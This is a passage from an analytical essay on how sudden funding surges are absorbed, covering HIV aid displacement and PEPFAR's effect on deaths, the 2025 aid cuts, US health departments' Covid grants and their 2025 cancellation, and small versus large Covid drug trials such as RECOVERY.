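Shiffman (2008), in *Has Donor Prioritization of HIV/AIDS Displaced Aid for Other Health Issues?*, tracked donor spending on HIV, population programmes, health systems and other infectious diseases from 1992 to 2005. HIV's share rose fast while aid for population programmes, such as family planning, stagnated. But total aid for health and population quadrupled, so funding for some other causes grew as well. Shiffman thought displacement was probably occurring and that the growth in total aid had lessened it. A comparison of trends cannot show how much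 donors would have given to family planning without the HIV campaign, and they might have given very little.

Lordan, Tang and Carmignani (2011) tried to estimate directly how HIV aid affected other health aid in *Has HIV/AIDS Displaced Other Health Funding Priorities?*. They compared changes in HIV aid to each country with changes in its other health aid, allowing for lasting differences between countries and worldwide trends. More HIV aid was associated with less aid for malaria and general health systems, but not with less for tuberculosis. They called the malaria effect large and worrying. It might partly reflect donors dividing up the work, with one moving its malaria money to a neighbouring country when another arrived with money for HIV. That would reduce the first country's malaria aid without reducing the worldwide total.

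Case and Paxson (2011), in *The Impact of the AIDS Pandemic on Health Services in Africa*, used household surveys from 14 countries to track care in pregnancy, births and vaccination for children born between 1988 and 2005. Care deteriorated most in regions with the most HIV. Regions with high and low rates of HIV began to diverge in the mid-1990s, years before the money arrived, so HIV funding cannot have caused all of the decline. The likely cause is the epidemic itself, which filled hospital beds and killed nurses.

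*HIV Donor Funding Has Both Boosted and Curbed the Delivery of Different Non-HIV Health Services in Sub-Saharan Africa* (Grépin 2012) compared changes in HIV aid with changes in services between 2003 and 2010. More HIV aid was associated with fewer childhood vaccinations in some countries, especially those with the fewest health workers. It was also associated with more blood tests in pregnancy, plausibly because clinics were already drawing blood to test for HIV. We would expect this pattern if staff were the binding constraint, because a nurse can add a test to an existing appointment but can't vaccinate children in a village while running an HIV clinic in town.

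Doctors and managers left government jobs for aid organisations. Sherr and colleagues (2012), in *Brain Drain and Health Workforce Distortions in Mozambique*, traced 723 doctors who qualified between 1980 and 2006. Of the 181 who left the public sector, 68 had emigrated, 75 worked for charities in Mozambique and 24 for donor agencies. More than a third of those who left government but stayed in the country had been senior managers. The study does not separate HIV money from other aid, and some of these doctors might otherwise have gone abroad. But experienced managers are hard to replace, and the aid organisations needed a health ministry that worked well.

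Malawi used donor money to add health workers as well as to compete for existing ones. From 2004 it raised the pay of 11 types of health worker by about half and expanded training. The number of workers in those jobs rose by 53% in five years, from 5,453 to 8,369. Part of the cost was a price effect, since existing staff also got the rise, but higher pay gave nurses a reason to stay when the country was losing them to Britain.

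Using data from 1995 to 2006, Lu and colleagues (2010) estimated in *Public Financing of Health in Developing Countries* that each extra dollar of health aid given to a government reduced its own health spending by between $0.43 and $1.14. At those rates, $100 million of aid could raise total health spending by as much as $57 million or lower it by as much as $14 million. Aid given to charities and other private groups was associated with higher government health spending.

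This evidence of supplanting is weaker than it looks because the data are poor. The International Monetary Fund and the World Health Organization (WHO) often gave different figures for the same government in the same year. Batniji and Bendavid (2012), in *Does Development Assistance for Health Really Displace Government Health Spending?*, reanalysed the data and found that the effect was no longer statistically significant when they removed outlying and doubtful values. Some supplanting seems likely, since finance ministers have other things to pay for, but the estimate of 43 cents is unreliable. Supplanting is also not always a waste. Moving the freed money to schools may do some good, and saving it prepares the government for the year the donor leaves.

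These studies cover health aid or HIV aid in general, so they do not show which of the three funders did the most harm. Lu and colleagues' 2010 result suggests that PEPFAR, which mostly paid private groups, would have replaced less government money than the Global Fund. But PEPFAR's recipients were probably the ones hiring ministry staff, so sending money to private groups may have worsened the ministries' loss of staff.

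### PEPFAR's effect on deaths

In *The President's Emergency Plan for AIDS Relief in Africa*, Bendavid and Bhattacharya (2009) compared PEPFAR's 12 African focus countries with 29 other African countries. Trends in HIV deaths were similar before the programme, but from 2004 to 2007 the annual change in deaths was 10.5% lower in the focus countries. They estimated the cost at about $2,450 per death averted. The share of the population living with HIV showed no such difference, but treatment can succeed without lowering that share because it keeps people with HIV alive. A weakness is that the death figures came from UNAIDS models, which estimate deaths partly from the number of people on treatment.

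Their later study with Holmes and Miller, *HIV Development Assistance and Adult Mortality in Africa* (2012), avoids this problem. It used surveys in which people reported the deaths of their siblings, covering more than 1.5 million adults in 27 countries, nine of them PEPFAR focus countries. After adjustment, the odds of an adult dying between 2004 and 2008 were 16% lower in the focus countries than in the others. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1% to 28%, so the true effect could have been small. But in Tanzania and Rwanda, deaths also fell more in districts where PEPFAR was more active. The study estimated that the programme prevented about 740,000 adult deaths in those years.

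This estimate counts adult deaths from every cause, so it already includes any that occurred because PEPFAR drew nurses away from other wards. It does not capture harm to children from the missed vaccinations that Grépin found. In *Assessing PEPFAR's Impact* (2022), the American health policy organisation KFF estimated that child mortality in countries with PEPFAR programmes fell by about 35% more than it otherwise would have, and that vaccination rates rose. The rise in vaccination contradicts Grépin's finding, but the estimated effect on mortality is suspiciously large. HIV caused only a few per cent of child deaths in Africa as a whole, so most of the fall must have come from wider benefits to health care or from other improvements in the same countries, such as bed nets against malaria.

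PEPFAR looks like an excellent use of money, even allowing generously for the displacement of other health services. Missed vaccinations would have had to cause an enormous number of child deaths to cancel out the 740,000 adult deaths averted, and child mortality was falling in most of these countries. The displacement studies support hiring more staff and coordinating donors better, but they are weak evidence that the surge should have been smaller.

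### How the programmes enlarged their own capacity

In rich countries around 2000, specialists treating HIV chose from many drug combinations and ordered frequent laboratory tests. Had African countries needed to do the same, the shortage of doctors would have stopped the expansion of treatment early. WHO instead recommended a few standard combinations that most patients could start on. Indian manufacturers put three drugs into one pill, which patients took twice a day. Clinics then needed to stock fewer products and teach staff fewer rules.

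The DART trial followed 3,316 HIV patients in Uganda and Zimbabwe to test how much laboratory monitoring mattered. Five-year survival was 90% with routine tests and 87% when doctors relied mainly on symptoms. The tests helped, but a country that could not afford them would save far more people by treating patients without them than by waiting for laboratories.

Programmes also used task-shifting, moving work from doctors to nurses and from nurses to less qualified staff. In *Task Shifting of Antiretroviral Treatment from Doctors to Primary-Care Nurses in South Africa* (2012), Fairall and colleagues randomly assigned 31 clinics either to let nurses prescribe antiretroviral drugs or to leave prescribing to doctors. Among patients waiting for treatment, deaths did not differ significantly overall between the two groups. Among patients already on treatment, 71% in the nurse-led clinics and 70%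 in the others had the virus under control after a year.

Fewer appointments per patient also helped. Suppose a nurse can handle 6,600 visits a year. If every patient comes once a month, that nurse can look after 550 people. If the patients are stable and come twice a year for six months of pills, the same nurse can look after 3,300. Countries could not have trained six times as many nurses in a few years, however much they spent, but less frequent visits had much the same effect for stable patients.

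Drug prices fell as demand rose, the opposite of the usual effect. A year's treatment cost more than $10,000 in 2000, but in 2001 an Indian company offered it for $350. PEPFAR at first bought mostly brand-name drugs, but generics rose from 15% of its purchases in 2005 to 89% in 2008. *Use of Generic Antiretroviral Agents and Cost Savings in PEPFAR Treatment Programs* (Holmes et al., 2010) estimated that buying generics had saved $323 million.

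Malaria drugs show what might have happened if HIV drugs had taken longer to make. The malaria drugs' main ingredient, artemisinin, comes from a plant, and Cohen and colleagues noted that it takes 12 to 24 months to get from planting to finished pills. When the Global Fund and WHO backed the drugs after 2003, the price of artemisinin rose to $1,200 a kilogram. Farmers and manufacturers then produced too much, and by 2007 the price had fallen to as little as $170. A factory can make HIV drugs in three to five months, so manufacturers could keep up with a surge in demand much more easily.

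Treatment expanded much more than most experts had expected. About 50,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were on treatment when President George W. Bush announced PEPFAR in January 2003. By September 2024, PEPFAR was supporting treatment for 20.6 million people worldwide. A 2002 estimate of absorptive capacity based on the number of African doctors and the price of the drugs would have been far too low, because both the work and the price changed.

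### The cuts of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the Trump administration froze foreign aid. Within days it allowed life-saving HIV treatment to resume, but it permitted preventive drugs only for pregnant and breastfeeding women. It later closed USAID, which had managed much of PEPFAR. In July the Global Fund, unsure whether donors would pay their pledges, cut $1.4 billion from grants it had already awarded, as Green reported in *Global Fund plans to cut $1.4 billion from grants it has already awarded*.

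Treatment generally held up better than prevention. UNAIDS reported in *Overcoming Disruption, Transforming the AIDS Response* (2025) that the number of people using preventive HIV drugs had fallen by 64% in Burundi and 38% in Uganda. In Nigeria, condom distribution fell by 55%. Donors and governments had rightly protected the drugs that keep existing patients alive, but new infections add patients who will need treatment for decades.

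The Global Fund also described shortages of HIV drugs and the closure of specialist sites, some of which moved their services into ordinary clinics. That move may eventually make care cheaper and easier to sustain, but it can also drive away sex workers or gay men who fear being recognised or reported at a public clinic. The Fund found gaps in the data as well, because the cuts had removed some of the people who counted patients, so early figures may understate the damage.

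South Africa was better placed than most countries because it bought nearly all its own HIV drugs. American money had covered about 17% of its HIV programme, much of it for staff. More than 8,000 health workers lost their jobs, including many who tested people or traced patients who had stopped treatment. These outreach jobs depended on a yearly American grant, unlike the cheap generic pills and nurses' authority to prescribe them.

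Poorer countries had less money of their own to replace lost aid. *Allocating Scarce Resources Strategically* (McCoy and Kinyua, 2012) reports that Global Fund money made up more than half of government health spending in three countries in 2009. UNAIDS found in mid-2025 that 25 of 60 countries planned to raise their own HIV spending, by about $180 million in total. That is roughly an eighth of what the Global Fund alone was cutting, though the Fund's cut also affected tuberculosis and malaria.

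UNAIDS projected that a permanent end to PEPFAR's support, with nothing to replace it, would cause about four million additional AIDS deaths by 2029. Instead, in September 2025 the State Department promised to keep paying for drugs and frontline health workers through the 2026 fiscal year while it negotiated agreements for governments to take over more of the cost. Governments can take over drug purchases more easily than staffing, because they can order the same pills from the same factories. To keep the health workers, they must create permanent posts, often at lower pay than the charities offered.

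Twelve disease programmes in eight countries are also due to lose the Global Fund's support in the current funding cycle, the largest number so far, according to the *Fiscal Year 2027 U.S. Investment Case for the Global Fund* by Friends of the Global Fight, which lobbies for the Fund. The lobby group also reported that progress against malaria had stalled after the 2025 cuts and had sharply reversed in some countries. Malaria can return within one rainy season if a country misses a distribution of bed nets. Deaths from interrupted HIV treatment and missed prevention will take longer to appear.

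## US health departments and the Covid money

When Covid-19 reached the United States in early 2020, Congress sent emergency money to about 3,000 state and local health departments, which trace outbreaks, run vaccination clinics and inspect restaurants. Many of the countries that received HIV money had never had enough clinics or nurses, but these departments had once been larger. Their staff fell from about 246,000 in 2008 to 206,000 in 2019, according to estimates collected in *Surging the Public Health Workforce* (Lee, Bosold and colleagues, 2023), a study for the federal Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

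The departments were partly suffering from the cuts that followed an earlier surge in funding. The main federal grant for public health emergencies lost about half its value after inflation between 2003 and 2021, according to KFF Health News' *Public Health Experts Worry About Boom-Bust Cycle of Support*. In Columbus, Ohio, such a grant paid for more than 20 staff in 2006 and about 10 when the pandemic began. Seattle's health department had practised mass vaccination until the money that followed 9/11 ran out. Ohio's computer system for reporting infections was older than the iPhone, and staff had to type some details into a comment box that nobody could search.

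The Public Health Accreditation Board's *Staffing Up* estimated that state and local health departments needed at least 80,000 more full-time posts, an 80% increase, to provide a minimum service. This was a better estimate of need than the states' 2003 equipment lists because it was based on staffing data. But it did not show how many epidemiologists a county could find and hire in a year, so it did not measure absorptive capacity.

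### Where the $800 billion went

Congress allotted more than $800 billion to support states' responses to Covid, according to KFF Health News' *Boom, Now Bust*. Most of this was general aid for governments with higher costs and uncertain revenue. One programme gave $350 billion to state, local, tribal and territorial governments. GAO found that Nevada used some of its share to keep its courts staffed, and that a Pennsylvania county spent $2.7 million running a nursing home.

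The sum meant for public health was much smaller. In *Colorado v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*, federal judge McElroy (2025) listed how much the CDC had awarded to state, local, tribal and territorial recipients under four laws, and how much the recipients had spent by 14 April 2025.

| Law | Awarded | Spent | Share spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARES Act, March 2020 | $2.11 billion | $1.81 billion | 86% |
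| Paycheck Protection and Health Care Enhancement Act, April 2020 | $11.65 billion | $10.03 billion | 86% |
| Supplemental relief act, December 2020 | $5.43 billion | $3.81 billion | 70% |
| American Rescue Plan, March 2021 | $18.96 billion | $12.24 billion | 65% |
| Total | $38.15 billion | $27.89 billion | 73% |

These awards total less than 5% of $800 billion. Including the roughly $6.3 billion for mental health and addiction services would raise that share only slightly. A state could therefore receive billions in Covid relief while its health department was laying off nurses.

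Four years after the American Rescue Plan, recipients had spent 65% of its public health money, whereas states had spent 94% of their 2004 homeland security grants after about four years. The comparison is a little unfair, because the CDC awarded some Covid money long after Congress approved it. In November 2022, health departments were still waiting for $3 billion that they were supposed to spend over five years on strengthening their workforce.

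### What slowed the spending

Some health departments could not spend the money until their state government accepted it. GAO found that departments in three of the five states it reviewed had waited three to nine months for certain CDC funds. In Missouri and Michigan, where many people resented Covid restrictions, some officials refused to spend any relief money on health departments.

Departments with money to spend then had to hire people. Some state and local governments capped the number of full-time employees even when federal money would have covered the salaries. Others had frozen pay or would not pay an epidemiologist more than other public employees. Most grants lasted three to five years, which made it risky to create permanent jobs. One official told Lee and colleagues that the "urgency with which the money was provided" made it hard to use in time.

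Limits on what staff could work on kept departments from making full use of the people they had. One department could not assign a hepatitis outbreak among homeless people to investigators hired under the Covid emergency order. Another could not move its diabetes prevention staff to Covid work, even though the pandemic had closed the sites where they worked. Federal reporting rules were so demanding that one department used local money to pay community groups for testing and vaccination.

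Small local departments usually received federal money through their state. This left them less time to spend it, and the state sometimes kept a share. The CDC began paying more local departments directly during the pandemic, but this mainly helped the larger ones.

Managers were scarce too. KFF Health News and the Associated Press counted at least 248 heads of state and local departments who resigned, retired or lost their jobs between April 2020 and March 2021, many after harassment or political pressure. Departments put people in supervisory jobs without changing their pay. One official told Lee and colleagues that the department initially planned to hire as many people as possible. Most of the departments interviewed had so many temporary workers and volunteers that they struggled to keep track of their staff.

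By May 2022, states had not spent hundreds of millions of dollars from a CDC grant for reducing health disparities, according to Route Fifty's *States Have Yet to Spend Hundreds of Millions of Federal Dollars* (2022). Rachel Greszler of the Heritage Foundation, who had opposed new Covid relief, said the delay showed that states need time to absorb a sudden influx of money. She was right about the delay, but it supports longer deadlines as much as smaller grants.

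### Letting others do the hiring

Health departments could get around slow government hiring most quickly by having someone else employ the staff. The CDC Foundation, a nonprofit that Congress created to support the CDC, hired roughly 4,000 epidemiologists, nurses, data specialists and others and placed them in about 100 health agencies. It had tried this during the opioid crisis with only 60 people. The foundation spent almost $289 million of Covid relief on the hiring effort, or about $72,000 per hire, according to KFF Health News' *Thousands of Experts Hired to Aid Public Health Departments*. In Chicago, its 66 employees made up as much as a tenth of the health department's workforce.

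The foundation attracted skilled people partly by paying more than the departments did, which annoyed some permanent staff. At least one interviewee knew of agencies that had raised their own salaries in response. The higher pay also made it harder for departments to keep the foundation's workers, because many would have had to take a pay cut to stay. Small departments got little from the scheme, since the foundation mostly placed people with states, territories, tribes and big cities.

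By November 2022 the foundation had spent nearly all the money, and it expected at most about 800 of its 4,000 hires to stay with the departments. The $3 billion workforce grant was due that month, after most of the contracts had expired. One epidemiologist with a doctorate had worked for the health departments of Illinois and Washington, D.C., and lost both jobs by the summer. A few months of interim funding might have kept many such people, for much less than it costs to recruit and train replacements.

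Departments also used commercial staffing agencies, which could find contact tracers quickly but had more trouble finding nurses and epidemiologists. Slow hiring procedures were evidently the main limit on recruiting contact tracers, who need little training. Recruitment of specialists was limited by the number of qualified people willing to accept a department's pay, which faster contracting could do little to increase.

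Nearly three-quarters of state and local public health workers switched to Covid work at some point. In one department, half the chronic disease staff were tracing contacts. The virus was the main cause of this displacement, and the new money probably reduced it by paying for outside help.

### What remained of the larger workforce

Local health departments employed about 153,000 people in 2019 and 182,000 in 2022, a rise of 19%, according to NACCHO, the association that represents them. In *Sustainability of the Growth of the Local Public Health Workforce* (2025), Patel, McCall and colleagues used NACCHO's surveys and found that the number of contract workers rose by 175% and the number of full-time employees by about 7%.

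Contract, part-time and seasonal workers made up at least three-fifths of the increase in staff. The total rose by 29,000, but a 7% rise in full-time staff would have added only about 11,000 even if all 153,000 people employed in 2019 had worked full-time. Some of the new full-time jobs also depended on temporary grants. Jorgenson and Naiman-Sessions reported a similar pattern at state agencies in *What Should Workforce and HR Leaders Know?*, with 38.9% more temporary and contract workers in 2022 than in 2019.

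The evidence on later years is weaker. Most officials whom Lee and colleagues interviewed in 2023 thought staffing had fallen back to about its pre-pandemic level. One local department had grown from 600 full-time posts to 1,200 in 2020, then shrunk substantially as contracts ended and staff quit. But these were impressions from 27 interviews, and a NACCHO survey found that local departments as a whole still added more jobs than they lost in 2022, though hiring was slowing.

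Layoffs began well before the government cancelled any grants in 2025. As its Covid money ran out, Washington State's health department cut more than 350 positions at the end of one year and expected to cut 349 more the next. Lubbock, Texas, used a five-year CDC grant to hire four specialists in sexually transmitted diseases. The federal government ended the grant two years early, during a syphilis outbreak, leaving the city to find almost $400,000 a year.

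Data systems and laboratories could outlast the temporary staff, but only if someone finished and maintained them. Washington State had spent more than $12 million on a new disease reporting system and was still 14 months from bringing it into use when the CDC cancelled the grant. Connecticut told the court that tens of millions of dollars already spent on data systems would go to waste. Both states were suing to keep the money and had reason to stress the loss, but a half-finished database is worth much less than a working one.

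A few cheaper additions looked more likely to last. The Medical Reserve Corps, a national network of local volunteers, gained about 140,000 members during the pandemic and had about 300,000 by 2023. The CDC also expanded a programme that places experienced epidemiologists in health departments, to put one in every state.

### The cancellation of March 2025

On 24 March 2025 the Trump administration began cancelling $11.4 billion in Covid-era grants, with immediate effect. Most of the money was for health departments, and some was for mental health and addiction services. CIDRAP News' *Trump administration axes COVID funding for state, community health departments* quotes a spokesperson as saying that HHS would "no longer waste billions of taxpayer dollars responding to a non-existent pandemic", and reports that Covid research grants were also cancelled. Minnesota lost $226 million and expected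 to lay off about 200 people, or 12% of its health department's staff.

Twenty-three states and the District of Columbia sued. McElroy blocked the cancellation on 3 April, and on 16 May ordered the government to restore the states' funding while the case continued. Her main reason was that Congress had already decided which money was no longer needed. In June 2023, a month after the Covid emergency ended, Congress took back $27 billion in pandemic funds but left existing grants alone. HHS had since extended some grants as far as June 2027 and told states how to use them for other diseases.

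The cancellation letters cited the end of the pandemic as "cause" for ending the grants. HHS had generally used that term for recipients who broke the rules of a grant. In court, it argued that states had failed to comply with their mental health and addiction grants by not spending the money. McElroy rejected this argument, which treated a low absorption rate as misconduct. HHS also pointed to more than $160 million that states had not used while it was available, but that was under 2% of the amount cancelled.

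The order protected only the places that sued, so a health department's money depended partly on whether its state or city had gone to court. Four local governments elsewhere were still due about $32.7 million and had to bring their own case. In *Harris County v. Kennedy* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia restored some of their grants but refused to restore funding nationwide.

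The government appealed McElroy's order in July 2025 and dropped the appeal within weeks. The states' case was still unresolved in September 2026, when both sides asked the court to pause it until the Supreme Court had dealt with a petition in another dispute, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *Termination of Public Health Grants*. In February 2026, HHS had tried to cancel another $600 million in CDC grants to four Democratic-led states, this time because the grants did not match the agency's new priorities. PBS's *Judge temporarily blocks HHS from rescinding public health grants* reported that a judge blocked those cuts for 14 days while the states challenged them.

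### One laboratory grant in Dallas County

Dallas County, Texas, received a Covid grant through its state in 2020. The state extended the grant and increased it several times, until it was worth $15.8 million. The county used it to hire two permanent employees and one temporary one for its public health laboratory, and to develop software that tracks specimens and test results. The county paid these expenses first and claimed reimbursement each month.

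After the emergency ended in May 2023, new terms let the staff work on other respiratory diseases as long as they also covered Covid. The state increased the budget again that October and in September 2024, and moved the end date to 31 July 2026. When the federal government cancelled the grant, the county had spent 82% of the money and had about $2.9 million left. If it had spent the money evenly from mid-2020 to July 2026, it would have used about 78% by then. The county was therefore on schedule, although the state had changed the schedule several times.

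The county told the court that funding cuts had cost the laboratory five posts, halved the staff working on the software and delayed its modernisation. It waited about nine months to sue. In *Dallas County v. Kennedy* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to restore the money for the time being. It ruled on 23 July, eight days before the grant would have ended anyway. The judge accepted that the county had suffered harm but could not tell how losing a grant that paid for two permanent employees had led to the loss of five posts. The county had lost another Covid grant on the same day as this one, and the $2.9 million was less than 1% of its health department's budget. The judge let the case continue but paused it until an appeals court ruled on a related one.

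The laboratory existed before the grant and kept running afterwards, with fewer staff. The outcome was less severe than the county's lawyers suggested, but the laboratory still lost capacity that the grant had been paying to build.

### Was the unspent money still needed?

HHS treated the unspent billions as left over from a finished emergency. That view is most convincing for the money departments received under the April 2020 law, which was largely for Covid tests. About $1.6 billion of it remained five years later, when far fewer people needed testing. HHS also sometimes granted an extension because a recipient had been unable to spend the money in time, so an extension doesn't prove careful planning.

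The departments said they were spreading the money over several years to rebuild. That explanation fits the American Rescue Plan better, because Congress wrote that law partly to "establish, expand, and sustain a public health workforce". The plan accounted for about two-thirds of the unspent money in McElroy's figures. The explanation also fits Dallas County's laboratory and Washington's reporting system, which both had work scheduled well into 2026.

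Both explanations are probably true of some grants, and slow hiring and late approvals also explain part of the balance. HHS could have checked which explanation applied to each grant by asking the departments what they had planned to buy, by when, and what would happen without the money. Because it cancelled the grants together without this check, nobody knows how much of the $11.4 billion was idle. The court rulings do not settle this either, because the judges were deciding whether HHS could lawfully cancel the grants, not whether the departments would spend the money well.

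The available evidence suggests that cancelling everything was a poor way to recover surplus funds. It also penalised the departments that had spent most slowly, whatever their reasons. A department that spent its whole grant on contractors in 2021 lost nothing in 2025, while one that had budgeted for five years of laboratory staff could lose funding for the last two. Health officials will therefore have good reason to spend the money as fast as they can in the next emergency.

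## Research on Covid and future pandemics

Health departments had to hire people before they could use their Covid money. Universities and hospitals already employed scientists and doctors who could switch to studying Covid, and by May 2020 more than 4% of new scientific papers were about it. Congress gave the NIH nearly $5 billion in emergency research money, but many scientists switched before they received any grant, out of alarm or curiosity or because their laboratories had closed. Myers had found that it took large sums to get scientists to change topics even slightly. In 2020 they switched easily, and the harder problem was getting useful work from people new to the subject.

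### The pivot penalty

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens to scientists' work when they change direction. It compared the journals cited in an author's new paper with those the author's papers had cited over the previous three years. The score, called a pivot, is one minus the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 0 if the author cites the same journals in the same proportions and 1 if the lists have no journal in common.

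Suppose 80% of a botanist's recent references were to a plant journal and 20% were to a genetics journal. A new paper by the botanist that cites the two journals equally scores 0.14. A new paper about a virus, with 80% of its references to a virology journal and 20% to the genetics journal, scores 0.94.

Hill and colleagues applied this measure to 25.8 million papers published between 1970 and 2020. They called a paper a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. About 7.4% of the papers with the smallest pivots were hits, compared with 2.2% of those with the largest. This gap appeared in nearly every field, at every career stage and in patents as well as papers, and it had grown over five decades.

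Scientists may change subject because they have run out of good ideas in the old one, and this, rather than the move itself, could explain the penalty for changing subject. Hill and colleagues therefore also studied pivots prompted by outside events, such as the retraction of papers that scientists had been building on, and still found a substantial penalty.

Covid was another such event. The researchers who wrote about it had moved unusually far from their earlier work, and their papers as a group drew unusually many citations because so many people were writing about the subject. But papers by those who had moved furthest were much less likely to become hits than papers by those who already worked on something close to Covid.

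Citations measure attention from other researchers, which is only loosely related to a paper's usefulness. In March 2020 a French team reported that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, cleared the virus from patients. The study had a few dozen patients and serious flaws, but researchers cited it thousands of times before the journal retracted it in 2024. Newcomers may also get fewer citations because established researchers don't know them. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier draft thought the analysis had neglected the benefits of pivoting and questioned measuring distance by journals instead of fields.

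Even if hits are a fair measure of value, scientists may have been right to make large pivots despite the penalty. On these figures, a scientist making the smallest pivot is about 3.4 times as likely to write a hit as one making the largest, so the largest pivot is worthwhile if a hit on the new subject is worth more than 3.4 times as much as a hit on the old one. That was probably true of many Covid questions in early 2020. But the calculation assumes that newcomers use up only their own time, and in clinical trials they used up much more.

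### Hundreds of trials too small to help

Researchers registered 683 Covid trials in the first 100 days of the pandemic, according to *The worldwide clinical trial research response to the COVID-19 pandemic*. They register between 250 and 342 HIV trials a year. Most of the Covid trials assigned patients to treatments at random, which is the best way to find out whether a drug works, but they were usually much too small.

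According to *Baseline results of a living systematic review for COVID-19 clinical trial registrations*, a trial needs 906 patients in each group, or about 1,800 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting a drug that cuts deaths by a quarter, from 20% of patients to 15%. McLean, Rashan and colleagues (2022), in *The fragmented COVID-19 therapeutics research landscape*, found 1,043 randomised trials of 32 leading treatments registered by May 2021, with a median size of 140 patients. With 70 patients in each group, we would expect 14 deaths without the drug and 10 or 11 with it, a difference that chance alone often produces.

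Many of these trials tested the same drugs. By June 2020, 132 of 562 randomised trials on the main American register were testing hydroxychloroquine or its relative chloroquine, according to *Characteristics of the Multiplicity of Randomized Clinical Trials for Coronavirus Disease 2019*. McLean and colleagues counted 418 registered studies of hydroxychloroquine alone by May 2021.

Some repetition is useful, since a drug might fail in dying patients and still help those with early symptoms. But if 100 small trials test a useless drug, and each has a one in 40 chance of showing a benefit by luck, two or three will probably show one. Pooling the patients from all the trials would have corrected for this, yet researchers on only 26% of the studies that McLean and colleagues found were willing to share individual patients' data.

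Janet Woodcock, who led the American government's effort to develop Covid drugs, estimated in 2020 that only about 6% of trial arms would yield data that doctors could act on (Pink Sheet, *COVID-19 Should Force Soul Searching Over Fragmented US Clinical Trials System*). An arm is a group of patients who receive the same treatment. By early 2021 she put the share of trials that were both randomised and large enough at 5%, according to *Where Are the Therapeutics to Combat COVID-19?* (Wechsler, 2021). She and Kevin Bugin, an FDA colleague, published the agency's analysis that year in *Trends in COVID-19 Therapeutic Clinical Trials*.

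Hutchinson, Klas and colleagues (2022), in *How informative were early SARS-CoV-2 treatment and prevention trials?*, found a higher figure. They studied 500 trials that began in the first half of 2020 and called a trial informative if it did not duplicate an earlier one, had a sound design and recruited its patients on time. Of the 194 trials they could assess on all three criteria, 30% were informative.

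The two estimates differ partly because Hutchinson and colleagues set no minimum number of patients. But their test was stricter in requiring that neither patients nor doctors know who was getting the drug, and more than half of the later-stage trials failed on that point alone. Blinding matters less when the outcome is death, so some of those trials were probably better than the test implies. Their figure for duplication depends even more on the definition. Only 4% of trials matched an earlier one in every respect, including the outcome measured, but 82% tested a similar treatment in similar patients.

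All these percentages count trials instead of patients, which exaggerates the waste, because a few large trials enrolled a large share of all participants. However, *COVID-19 Lessons Learned* (2022), the Reagan-Udall Foundation's summary of a workshop held for the FDA, concluded that small trials had often used up the available patients and hospital staff by the time most of the larger, well-designed trials were ready. Woodcock also described shortages of research supplies. Francis Collins, the NIH director, warned at the workshop that badly designed trials can do more harm than good in a pandemic, according to the foundation's slides (2021).

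Drug trials were limited mainly by the supply of patients and of staff to enrol them, and nobody was rationing either. Hutchinson and colleagues found that 70% of trials with an American site recruited adequately, compared with 82% of trials without one, and suggested that American trials were competing with each other for patients. Funding another hundred drug trials in the United States would probably have made this competition worse.

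### How RECOVERY avoided the problem

British researchers had access to the same drugs and the same kinds of patients, but they put a large share of the patients into one trial, RECOVERY. Peter Horby and Martin Landray of Oxford University wrote its plan on 10 March 2020 and enrolled the first patient nine days later, according to HDR UK's *Filling in the gaps*. The trial soon covered 176 hospitals. During the first wave it enrolled 13% of all Covid patients in British hospitals (James Lind Library's *The RECOVERY trial platform*).

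The hospitals could start quickly because the National Health Service already had a research network, with research nurses and a way to decide which studies came first. The four chief medical officers of the United Kingdom wrote to doctors asking them to give unproven drugs only as part of a trial where possible. In many other countries, hospitals had written unproven drugs into their treatment guidelines, which made doctors reluctant to assign treatments at random.

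Horby and Landray also kept the work for each hospital to a minimum. They modelled the trial on ISIS-2, a heart attack study from the 1980s. Almost any adult in hospital with Covid could join, the main outcome was whether the patient died, and researchers took much of the other information from routine health records. The protocol, which tells hospitals how to run the trial, was 22 pages long. BioPharma Dive reported that even after it had grown to 33 pages, it was less than a tenth as long as the NIH's protocol for a trial of the antiviral remdesivir. Many hospitals with little research experience ended up among the best recruiters. The simple protocol let ordinary hospitals do work that usually needs a research centre, just as simple HIV treatment had let nurses do work that once needed doctors.

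RECOVERY needed fewer patients because it compared several drugs with one control group. Four separate trials, each with 2,000 patients on a drug and 2,000 controls, would need 16,000 people. One trial with 2,000 patients on each of the four drugs and a shared control group of 4,000 would need 12,000, and each comparison would be more precise. The researchers could also drop a drug once they had an answer and add another without setting up a new trial.

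In June 2020, less than three months after the first patient joined, RECOVERY showed that hydroxychloroquine did not help hospital patients and that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths by a third among patients on ventilators and by a fifth among those receiving oxygen. Landray later cited an estimate that dexamethasone had saved 600,000 lives worldwide, according to the limbic, a medical news site. That figure depends on how many doctors would have used steroids anyway, but the true number is surely large. The trial eventually found four life-saving drugs and six of little or no benefit, according to the Oxford Big Data Institute.

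Not every field could copy this. *Additional consensus recommendations for conducting complex innovative trials of oncology agents* points out that RECOVERY had a sudden influx of very sick patients, mostly familiar drugs, and an outcome it could measure after 28 days. Cancer trials rarely have any of these. American hospitals had the same advantages in 2020, but they lacked the network and the agreed priorities.

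Landray's career is also a reason to interpret the pivot penalty with caution. He had spent years running trials on heart disease, so a Covid trial was a large pivot when measured by the journals he cited, but his methods hardly changed. A funder choosing among newcomers after a shock might do well to give more weight to whether their skills fit the new problem than to whether they have published on it.

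### The research that Covid displaced

RECOVERY was fast partly because other studies were held back. In March 2020 the British research network stopped setting up most non-Covid studies in hospitals, and many research nurses moved to Covid trials or to ordinary wards.

Massimo Riccaboni and Luca Verginer measured the worldwide effect in *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientific Research in the Life Sciences* (2022) by comparing 3.6 million papers on subjects related and unrelated to Covid, before and after the outbreak. Papers on unrelated subjects fell by 10% to 12%, and publications from clinical trials by 24%. Grants also shifted away from unrelated subjects. This is better evidence of displacement than the microbiologists had in 2005, because it covers a whole literature instead of four review panels. But journals were rushing Covid papers into print, so some of the other papers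 may only have been delayed.

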